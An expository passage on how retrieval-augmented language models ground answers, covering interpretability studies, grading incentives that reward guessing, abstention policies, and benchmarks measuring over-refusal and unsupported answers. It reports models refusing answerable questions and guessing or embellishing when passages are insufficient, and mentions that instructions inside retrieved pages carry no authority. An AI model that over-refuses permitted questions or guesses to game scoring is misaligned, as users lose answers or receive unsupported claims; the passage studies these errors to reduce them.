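Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in supported responses than in unsupported ones. Unsupported responses had higher parametric scores, especially in the later layers. The heads most closely linked to errors tended to be "copying heads", which make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output, though the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46).

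In 77.5% of the unsupported cases, the model's attention heads focused on the relevant part of the context, but the information did not appear in the answer.

To test these components' effect on the output, Sun and colleagues scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes disrupted the model's predictions of supported responses more than the same changes to neighboring components did. They present the size of the effect only in a chart. The test shows that faithful answers depend on these components, but a tenfold increase is so far from normal operation that it provides little evidence about what causes ordinary errors.

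Their detector combines the two scores into one number and reaches an AUC of 0.75 on Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth, against 0.73 for the best rival method. On a second dataset, it reaches 0.79 against 0.71. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported response scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two scores therefore help identify unsupported responses, but they leave many errors unexplained.

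When Llama could answer correctly without any passages, it used the context better, and its feed-forward networks added less. This result complicates the idea that parametric knowledge causes unsupported answers, since knowing the answer seems to help a model use the passages. The harmful additions may come from weak associations the model uses when it doesn't know the answer, rather than from well-learned facts that override the text.

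*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the earlier decision of whether to answer at all. It shows how a model can have an internal signal that it should abstain from an unanswerable question and still answer. Because the paper looks at unanswerable questions, its results do not explain embellished answers to answerable ones.

Just before a model writes its first token, they compare two of its raw scores:

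Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

Here z(answer) is the highest score of any token that starts an ordinary reply, and z(abstain) is the highest score of any token that starts a phrase such as "Don't know". A positive Δ means the model leans toward answering. Across ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but 27% of the unanswerable questions had a Δ of zero or more.

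To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward network, without changing the model's weights. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. Components whose gates stayed open in the run that pushed them closed promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed in the run that pushed them open promote abstention. The two groups together make up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

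Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised over-refusal from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. Unexpectedly, removing the answering components switched far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). These components evidently help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so "answering" is too simple a label for them.

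A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity worked better than amplifying parts of the circuit. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and cut over-refusal from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components reached only about 69%. The models therefore contained useful information about when to abstain that their decisions did not fully reflect.

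### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training language models to predict text makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading them then rewards guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* first considers base models. Many facts, such as Kalai's own birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. An open-source model gave three different wrong dates for that birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Kalai and colleagues link writing to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce some false ones when it writes.

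For such arbitrary facts, the proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version in *Nature*, builds on an established statistical estimate. The share of training examples that occur exactly once approximates the chance that a new example is absent from the training data. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a sample occur only once, about a fifth of new ones will be unfamiliar. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that errors on arbitrary facts do not depend on flaws in the data or on the transformer design. Any model whose probabilities are well calibrated in the paper's statistical sense will make such errors.

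One such fact is when a particular restaurant's happy hour starts and ends. A model can learn from thousands of pages that happy hours have set times without learning that restaurant's times.

The second part concerns grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a chance of about 1 in 365, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty in their scoring, which they think would do more than adding more hallucination tests.

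RAG benchmarks that compare an answer with a key create the same incentive. They can also encourage embellishment, because an answer with the right year and an invented detail may get full marks.

The main objection to the grading account is that it shows an incentive without measuring its effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". If grading were the dominant cause, we would expect models to answer when they should abstain much more often than the reverse. But the ten models Nguyen and colleagues tested made the two errors about equally often. Other parts of their training may have made them more cautious, and the theory does not specify how strong each influence should be.

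The account also fits some errors in this section better than others. It explains why a model supplies a missing time for a happy hour, but it explains much less well why a model reads two correct ranges of weeks and combines them wrongly, since the passage gave the model the information it needed to answer without guessing.

Developers can train models to rely more on the passages without waiting for the benchmarks to change. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to their training data, so the model had to follow the text to be marked correct. On new questions whose answers also appeared in the training data, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 percentage points.

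## Deciding how strictly a model should keep to its passages

Developers can train a model to rely more on its passages, but first they have to decide how strictly it should keep to them. The choice matters most when the passages cover only part of a question. If the birth-year passage is missing for the *Parasite* question, developers can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Reply | Typical use |
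|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | "1969." | Brainstorming, casual questions |
| Answer from the context and label anything else | "The passages name Bong Joon-ho as the director. They don't give his birth year, but from general knowledge it is 1969." | Research on public topics, technical help |
| Answer the covered part and decline the rest | "The passages name Bong Joon-ho as the director but don't give his birth year." | Legal and medical lookup, customer support |
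| Refuse whatever the context does not settle | "The passages don't answer this question." | Software that fills in a form and can't use half an answer |

Legal and medical lookups call for one of the two stricter policies, because a wrong answer can do serious harm and the reader usually needs a source. Declining only the missing part tends to work better than refusing outright. A lawyer who asks for a filing deadline and the penalty for missing it can still use the deadline if the passages omit the penalty. Joren and colleagues say a system should put accuracy first in medicine and answer as much as possible in creative work.

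In customer support, how strictly a model should keep to its passages depends on the kind of claim. A company's refund period appears only in its own documents, and what a model learned about refunds in training comes from other companies, so the model should never give a refund period that its passages don't state. It can rely more on its training for general help, such as how to clear a browser's cache.

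A model asked to summarize a document rarely needs to refuse. It just has to add nothing, since the user wants only what the document contains. Brainstorming requires the model to add material, because someone who asks for café names based on a short brief wants ideas that aren't in it.

A system can also choose the policy for each question. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that chooses between a guarded prompt, a free prompt and an immediate refusal. (An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target for something like cost or error rate.) Under the guarded prompt, the model must use only the context and reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. The free prompt is an instruction to answer using the context, and it neither forbids nor encourages outside knowledge. An immediate refusal uses few resources because it skips the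 search, but the system then cannot tell the user which part of the answer is missing.

### What counts as outside the context

It is easy to see whether the passages contain a birth year, but much harder to see whether they contain enough to answer an open-ended request. Joren and colleagues, who studied only question answering, give the example "Summarize the reviews of 5-star hotels in Mallorca". The passages might contain reviews without the hotels' star ratings, or cover three hotels out of forty. The definition of sufficient context doesn't help much, because it requires only that the passages support some plausible answer, and even two reviews support some summary.

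Other requests require outside knowledge. If a tenant asks what to watch out for in a lease, the model needs knowledge of other leases to tell which clauses are unusual. If it may use only the lease itself, it can do little more than list the terms.

Applying the policy to individual claims is more practical than applying it to whole requests. The model may use general knowledge to understand the passages, do arithmetic and choose what to mention, but every factual claim about the subject must come from the passages. In an answer about a lease, for example, "The landlord may enter without notice" needs a clause in the lease to support it. "That is unusual" relies on knowledge from outside the lease, so the designer has to decide whether the model should label it as such or leave it out.

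Some claims remain difficult even under this rule. For example, "None of the reviews mentions noise" is a claim about every review, but the model receives only the ones that the search returned. The passages can support only the narrower claim that none of the retrieved reviews mentions noise.

### What a strict rule gives up

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how much a strict instruction can lower a model's accuracy. A model told to answer only from its context abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Even with the passages the search normally returned, it scored about six points lower than with none. The losses came from eight questions where the search had missed the answer. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages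 and "Not enough information" with them.

The model followed the instruction exactly. These questions were also about well-known people and things, which is close to the worst case for a strict rule. If they had been about a company's internal documents, the model would have had little useful knowledge to withhold.

Joren and colleagues report that models answer correctly 35–62% of the time when the context is insufficient, though this range fits only the larger models, and only roughly. A perfectly enforced strict rule would have turned nearly all of these correct answers into abstentions. Whether that would be a loss depends partly on how the models arrived at these answers. Joren and colleagues sort them into eight types but don't count how many belong to each.

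Some correct answers are lucky guesses. One question is whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and another is which of two bands has more members. A model can get either right without knowing anything. Users would not want these answers, because a model that guesses also gives wrong answers in equally confident wording.

A model can also get ambiguous questions right by luck. One question asks for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*, which has many cast members. A model that picks the cast member in the answer key gets full marks, but a real user would be better off if it asked which cast member they meant.

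Other correct answers need only a small inference. One model was asked who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. Its passages described the title as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Most users would want the answer "Walt Disney", perhaps with the assumption stated.

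The question about *Claudine's Return* required more from the model, which had to supply an actress's television role from memory. Under a labeled policy, the user would get the role with a warning that it came from memory, while under the third policy they would get the list of actresses and a note that their roles are missing.

One question asks how many women cyclists have won all three Grand Tour equivalents in the same year. The model had to match lists of events with lists of winners, but it may not have needed outside knowledge. If the lists were complete, the correct answer was grounded and the rater was wrong to call the context insufficient. The user would want the answer along with the matching names and years.

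The two remaining types are errors by the automatic graders and answers the model already knew without passages. This prior knowledge is probably the main source of correct answers, but models still answered many questions correctly after Joren and colleagues removed those the models could answer without passages. Incomplete passages therefore seem to help models reach answers they could not reach alone, though some of these answers must be lucky guesses.

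### When an answer is worth the risk

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, but a designer can. Let a correct answer score +1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which gives

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, c is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and at c = 9 it is 90%. Guessing at random on a yes-or-no question is worthwhile only if c is below 1.

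The same arithmetic can test a rule of refusing every question with insufficient context. Without the rule, a model that answers a share r of these questions correctly and a share w wrongly has an average score of r − cw on them. With the rule, it scores 0. The rule therefore raises the average score when c is greater than r/w.

The human-labeled examples from Joren and colleagues include 52 with insufficient context. The models date from 2024, so the results only illustrate the calculation.

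| Model | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered | Refusal pays if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 15.4% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 19.2% | 29% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 34.6% | 22% | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 36.5% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 40.4% | 19% | 0.24 |

For GPT-4o, blanket refusal is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. In law or medicine, the ratio of harm to good would probably be well above 1.5, so blanket refusal would make sense for all five models.

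These break-even points are rough. If one of GPT-4o's 12 correct answers had been wrong, its break-even point would drop from 1.5 to 1.2. Break-even points also depend on the questions. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have been right about as often as wrong when the context was insufficient, so its break-even point there would be about 1.

The calculation also assumes that the system labels every context correctly. The automatic rater mislabeled eight of the 115 examples in the full set, marking four sufficient contexts as insufficient and four insufficient ones as sufficient. A system that relied on it would have refused four questions with sufficient context, which the models usually get right. If the models did about as well on the mislabeled questions as on others of the same kind, GPT-4o's break-even point would rise to about 1.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 0.4.

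Abstaining may also have a cost. If each refusal sends a customer to a human agent at cost *a*, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3 and *a* = 0.4, the system should answer when it is more than 65% likely to be right, instead of 75%.

A blanket rule treats near-certain answers and wild guesses alike. A system that could estimate p for each question would keep more of the correct answers at the same level of risk, if its estimates were good.

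### Refusal or a labeled answer

The main argument for strict refusal is that readers cannot check an unsourced claim. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends citations partly because they help readers verify an answer. Even a correct answer from the model's memory is therefore worth less than a sourced one. If it is worth v instead of 1, and the penalty for a wrong answer is c, the confidence threshold for answering becomes c/(v + c). With c = 1.5, halving the value of a correct answer raises the threshold from 60% to 75%.

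The argument for labeled answers is that refusal discards useful knowledge. A user who gets a refusal may then ask a chatbot that has no sources. A model's own knowledge can also reveal errors in the passages. Given the passage that misprints Bong's birth year as 1959, a model allowed to add its own knowledge with a label can give 1969 as the year it learned in training.

Labels can also make mistakes less harmful. Suppose c is 2, so the model should give an unlabeled answer only if it is more than 67% likely to be right. A reader who treats a labeled claim with caution might gain 0.8 instead of 1 when it is correct, and lose 0.5 instead of 2 when it is wrong. The threshold for a labeled answer is then 0.5/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 38%. These values are invented, and if readers ignore the label, the threshold stays at 67%.

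The labels also have to be right, which is hard because a model keeps no record of which claims came from the passages and generates the labels like any other text. If it attaches "according to the passages" to a claim from its training data, the reader is worse off than with no label. A system that offers labeled answers should check each claim against the passages separately.

Labeled answers are most useful on public subjects that the model knows well, for readers who can judge or check a claim themselves. For private or fast-changing facts, the model's memory is of little use, so readers lose almost nothing when it declines to answer the part its passages don't cover.

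### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a set of guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking implies that c is greater than zero but doesn't set its value. Because it is based on truth rather than support, a correct answer from memory ranks above an abstention even if no passage backs it up.

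Developers who want a stricter policy can impose one. OpenAI gives developers' instructions priority over users' instructions, so a user should not be able to override a documents-only rule. Instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. A model can therefore take facts from a retrieved page but should ignore any instruction on the page to go beyond the documents.

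Several other defaults in the October 2025 version affect grounding. A model should leave out inessential details it is uncertain about, which would remove many invented details such as opening hours. When it translates or reformats a text, it should change only what the user asked it to. For brainstorming, OpenAI encourages creative risks, but not at the expense of truthfulness. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

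OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model, gives developers two sample instructions. The strict one tells the model to use only the supplied documents and to decline if they don't contain the answer, "even if a user insists". The looser one lets it add some of its own knowledge when the question requires basic facts and it is confident of the answer. It doesn't tell the model to label what it adds, so designers who want labels have to include that themselves. For long documents, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests tying claims to named sections, which makes them easier to check.

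Models can respond very differently to the same message that a search has failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returns such a message along with the reason for the failure. With Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this more than tripled abstentions on unanswerable questions and cut hallucinated answers by 84%, without reducing accuracy on answerable ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. For those two, the paper recommends putting the instruction to abstain in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It also advises developers to decide how many false refusals they will accept, because in practice catching more unanswerable questions means refusing more answerable ones.

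In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) caution that adding warnings to the context to make a model more careful can increase over-refusal. They offer this as a possible explanation for a small drop in one score, but did not test it directly.

Xu and colleagues had built an assistant for a seven-channel EEG device, which records electrical activity in the brain. Two models classified 36 requests as supported, conditional, unsupported or not implemented. Rejections of feasible requests fell from 27.8% with a generic prompt to 11.1% with documents about the hardware and software. They fell again to 8.3% when the researchers added a policy, scientific limits and worked cases, even though this version contained the most warnings. The share of answers that met all their criteria fell from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference of one answer in 72.

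The rejection rates seem to be percentages of all 72 answers in each condition, but only 34 of those answers were to feasible requests. If so, rejections of feasible requests fell from 20 of 34 to 6 of 34, and the true over-refusal rates were about twice the reported percentages.

With all the documents in the prompt, the models made 15 wrong decisions, 13 of them on conditional requests, which a model should accept with a caveat. In seven cases they left out the caveat, and in six they rejected the request. For example, one request asked about a brain-wave measurement made during a listening task. The model should have described the measurement but declined to locate its source in the auditory cortex. The models often chose the wrong label even though they had one for such cases, so a prompt that offers only "answer" or "refuse" is likely to produce more of these mistakes.

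## Testing whether a model answers and abstains correctly

Once developers have chosen a policy, they can write a test for it and run the test on the unchanged model. Without that baseline, they can't tell whether a new prompt or further training reduced errors or just replaced one kind with another.

### Setting up the test

The test needs questions with both sufficient and insufficient context. A good way to get both is to use each question twice. In one version, the prompt contains the passages needed for the answer along with near-miss passages. In the other, more near-miss passages replace the needed ones. Because the question stays the same, any change in the model's behavior comes from the passages.

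*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tests small models on prompts that each hold five passages. To make a question unanswerable, the test replaces the passages that contain the answer with the highest-ranked search results that do not. Because the number of passages stays the same, a model cannot use a shorter prompt as a clue that it should abstain.

Removing a passage does not guarantee that the context is insufficient, because another passage may state the same fact in different words. Questions labeled answerable can also lack sufficient context, as did more than half of those that Joren and colleagues sampled from Musique. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions by hand.

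Each reply then goes into one of six cells.

| Outcome | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The desired result, if the context supports every claim | A lucky guess or an answer from memory |
| Wrong | A reading or reasoning error, or an invention | An invention or a false memory |
| Abstained | Over-refusal | The desired result |

A separate check then compares each claim in the reply with the passages, because a reply that matches the answer key may still include claims the passages don't support. Abstentions need this check too, since a model can decline to give Bong Joon-ho's birth year but still add biographical details that aren't in the passages.

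### The metrics

Suppose a test has N₁ questions with sufficient context and N₂ with insufficient context. On the N₁ questions, the model gives C correct answers and abstains F times. On the N₂ questions, it abstains R times.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions the model handles correctly: (C + R) / (N₁ + N₂).
- *Balanced accuracy* gives the two kinds of question equal weight: ½ (C/N₁ + R/N₂).
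- The *rate of answering when the model should abstain* is 1 − R/N₂.
- The *false abstention rate*, or over-refusal rate, is F/N₁.
- *Coverage* is the share of all questions the model answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct.
- The *penalty-weighted score* is the average over all questions of +1 (correct), −c (wrong) and 0 (abstained).

Setiawan counts false abstentions only on questions that the model answers correctly when all five passages support the answer. This separates being too cautious from being unable to answer.

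As an example, three models take a test with 1,200 answerable and 251 unanswerable questions. The first always abstains. The second never abstains and gets 75% of the answerable questions right. The third, invented for comparison, gets 840 of the answerable questions right and 180 wrong, and abstains on the other 180. It also abstains on 201 of the unanswerable questions. The penalty-weighted scores count any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.

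| Metric | Always abstains | Never abstains | Abstains selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.3% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Answers when it should abstain | 0% | 100% | 19.9% |
| False abstention rate | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Score at c = 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Score at c = 4 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.06 |

The model that never abstains has a much higher accuracy than the one that always abstains, mainly because the test has almost five times as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. On balanced accuracy, the model that always abstains scores higher, at 50%, even though it is useless. If a test scored only the decision to answer or abstain, both models would get a balanced accuracy of 50%.

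The selective model is best on both measures, but at c = 4 it scores slightly lower than a model that never answers, because it loses 920 points for its 230 bad answers and gains only 840 for its 840 good ones. Developers should therefore report the two error rates alongside any combined score. They can also recalculate accuracy for the mix of questions they expect from users. The model that never abstains is more accurate than the one that always abstains only if more than 57% of the questions are answerable.

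One model can also have higher coverage while another has higher selective accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that require a web search. Gemini 3 Pro attempted 95.6% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 77.8% and got 89.7% of those right. Because it attempted more, Gemini answered 83.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 69.8%.

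### Recognizing different flaws in the context

A missing fact is only one reason to abstain. To test others, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, had language models introduce flaws into answerable questions and their passages, using a catalog of 176 alterations. The flaws are of six kinds:

- ambiguous wording;
- contradictions, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million;
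- missing information;
- false premises, such as a question about a company's nonexistent "Mars division";
- the wrong level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries;
- requests for an opinion or prediction, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful when the passage gives only their dimensions.

Each flaw comes in mild, medium and severe versions. The model should still be able to answer when the flaw is mild, but should refuse when it is medium or severe. Four models wrote the alterations and checked each other's, and Muhamed and colleagues kept only those that all four approved. An expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample of the single-document questions and 88.3% of a sample of the multi-document ones. The final single-document set has 1,600 questions and the multi-document set has 1,506, with each set derived from 100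 originals that leading models had answered well.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on multiple documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was highest at 47.4%. A refusal counts only if the model also gives the right reason, and models often cited missing information when the problem was something else. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model answered more than half of the questions it should have refused. The reason matters if the system acts on it, for instance by searching again for a missing fact or showing both sides of a contradiction. A developer who only wants to know whether the model refused needs the share of questions it should have refused but answered.

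On single documents, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but its accuracy in naming the reason was 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. That figure probably overstates how often it would wrongly refuse in ordinary use, because even the "answerable" questions contained a mild flaw.

Two of the researchers work at Amazon, and the test included Amazon's Nova models, though none of these models came first. Claude Sonnet 4's role is a more direct concern because it helped write and check the questions and also judged the single-document replies, where it had the best refusal accuracy.

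### Measuring over-refusal

In RefusalBench's single-document test, models that answered fewer questions they should have refused tended to refuse more questions they should have answered (r = −0.78). *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with questions about fictional companies, products and people. No model could know these answers from training, so the test is a better guide to how models handle private documents than one based on public facts.

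The test has 54 answerable questions in Japanese, each with at least eight passages. Another 54 are the same questions without the relevant passages. Three more questions have contradictory evidence, and another three have passages that break off too early. Itai and colleagues also translated the whole set into English. The table gives percentages for some of the 15 models, with Japanese first.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Over-refusal |
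|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0 / 96.7 | 14.8 / 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 / 93.3 | 3.7 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 / 93.3 | 5.6 / 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 88.3 | 0.0 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3 / 86.7 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 / 83.3 | 20.4 / 22.2 |

Claude abstained most often when it should have, but it also had the highest rate of over-refusal, which means declining questions that the passages can answer. GPT-5 abstained nearly as often when it should have, with only a quarter of Claude's over-refusals, so the trade-off between the two errors isn't fixed. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both in Japanese. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models abstain when they can't work out an answer that the passages support. If so, better reasoning could reduce over-refusal without making a model less likely to abstain when it should.

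With 54 answerable questions, each one changes the over-refusal rate by almost two percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between languages is harder to dismiss. Claude refused 8 of the questions in the original Japanese and 20 in English translation. A team should test in the language its users write in.

The researchers work for neoAI, a Tokyo company that paid for the experiments. It had no model of its own in the test.

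### Gaps in a product's document collection

Those two benchmarks give the model its passages directly, but a test of a finished product also has to cover the search for passages. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) uploaded the same 1,000 documents to three commercial RAG products and asked each product 1,000 factual questions three times. They had collected one web page per question and later found that 18 pages did not contain the answer. They left these gaps in place and counted any answer to those 18 questions as a violation, even if it was true.

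The score uses a penalty of c = 4, so answering pays only if the system is more than 80% likely to be right.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Gap questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini RAG (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
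| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not applicable | −1.933 |

The three products were almost equally reliable when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they answered questions the collection could not settle. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were true. A buyer comparing only the share of correct answers would have chosen Gemini.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Their product came last of the three on the main score, and they released their logs so that others could check the results. The CustomGPT.ai product had the lowest rate on the gap questions, but 18 questions are too few to distinguish it from OpenAI's product. The instructions also differed, because Do Rosario and colleagues told the OpenAI and Gemini products to decline when the collection lacked the answer, but later discovered that their own product had never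 received this instruction.

The ranking also depends on whether true answers from memory count as correct. With a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini, 0.645 to 0.588. If true answers to gap questions had counted as correct, Gemini would have stayed ahead, at about 0.698 to 0.665. The stricter rule makes sense for a product meant to answer only from its documents, but the other ranking is more useful to a buyer who would accept those answers.

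CustomGPT.ai's abstentions show why a test should record what the search returned. The product declined 289 times on questions whose answers were in the collection. In 258 of those cases it returned no citations, which suggests that the search had found nothing useful. The product failed its user, but the model was right to abstain, and training it to answer more often would have encouraged guessing.

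Other failures occurred after the search had succeeded, so better search would not have fixed them. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer. In one part of the paper, they report that in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, the system abstained even though it had retrieved the answer. In another part, they describe the same third as a mixture of abstentions and wrong answers.

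### Grounding scores for frontier models

The tests so far mostly have short answers. To test long answers, Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, which gives a model a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. In the second version, by Cheng and colleagues, the documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and the requests include questions, summaries and rewriting. Two judging models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. They also disqualify evasive replies, because a model could otherwise get a high score by saying almost nothing. An example is replying "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons.

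These were some of the scores in December 2025:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Developers have since replaced these models, so a team should test its own candidates instead of assuming the latest release is the most faithful.

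Every request in FACTS Grounding can be answered from its document, so the scores don't show whether a model abstains when it should. Google built the benchmark and supplied one of the judges, and Google models had the top scores in December 2025. The second judge, from OpenAI, reduces the risk of favoritism, though OpenAI's models were also tested.

### Errors in the grading

The judges are a bigger problem than the choice of tasks. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The published rates imply that people rated 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 33 of the ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 42 grounded ones, agreeing with people 75.9% of the time. GPT-5 caught 46 but wrongly rejected 69, agreeing 71.6% of the time. A judge that rated every response as grounded would have agreed 78.8% of the time, so overall agreement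 is a poor way to choose a judge.

Errors of this size distort the scores. If a judge passes a share s of grounded responses and a share f of ungrounded ones, a model whose responses are grounded with frequency g will get a score of

r = s·g + f·(1 − g)

Averaged over the two judges, s is about 0.78 and f about 0.42. A perfectly grounded model would therefore score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2's 76.17% would be close to the maximum. This calculation is rough because the judges may make different errors on different models. For example, o3 scored below 42%, which these rates alone cannot explain, although disqualified replies might. Still, a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of the responses were ungrounded.

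A team can estimate s and f by labeling a few hundred of its own model's responses by hand, including plenty of ungrounded ones, and then solve for g:

g = (r − f) / (s − f)

If s and f are close together, small errors in either will change g a lot, so the team needs a better judge. Specialized detectors also have limits, which Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* as a motive for new work at Vectara, a RAG company that has used its own detector for its hallucination leaderboard since 2023.

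Judges may also favor certain models. In RefusalBench's single-document set, models approved 91.0% of their own alterations and 82.1% of other models', although Claude Sonnet 4 was much stricter with its own alterations. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges from different companies, which agreed unanimously on 98.9% of gradings. Their task was easier, since they only had to compare short answers with an answer key. A usage limit initially left 815 gradings without all three votes. Adding the missing votes changed 12 grades, 10 in favor of CustomGPT.ai.

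Some grading errors come from the grading rules. LIT-RAGBench marked "500 MB" wrong because the question asked for gigabytes. If the software that receives the answer requires a particular unit, the prompt should specify it. Otherwise, the judge should accept either unit.

Abstentions are hard to count because models often combine a disclaimer with an answer. A simple classifier may record "The passages don't give his birth year, but it is 1969" as a refusal because it contains a phrase typical of one. It may count "The passages name Bong Joon-ho as the director but don't give his birth year" as an attempt because it includes a fact, even though it gives no birth year. Classifiers can also stop working without warning, as Do Rosario and colleagues found in a trial run. Their classifier's fallback would have marked every abstention as a wrong answer.

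Setiawan avoids the guesswork by making the model mark every reply as "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field. This works well for short questions, but the forced choice may change how the model behaves, and the field has no option for a partial answer. For a product that replies in ordinary prose, it is better to grade separately whether the reply gives the requested fact and whether it admits that the passages lack it. The disclaimer followed by "1969" then counts as a labeled answer, which some policies allow and others forbid.

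A test that checks answers only against an answer key counts correct answers from the model's memory as successes, even though they are failures under a policy that allows answers only from the retrieved documents. Developers should count these answers separately so that they can score the model under that policy or one that allows answers from memory, without rerunning the test.

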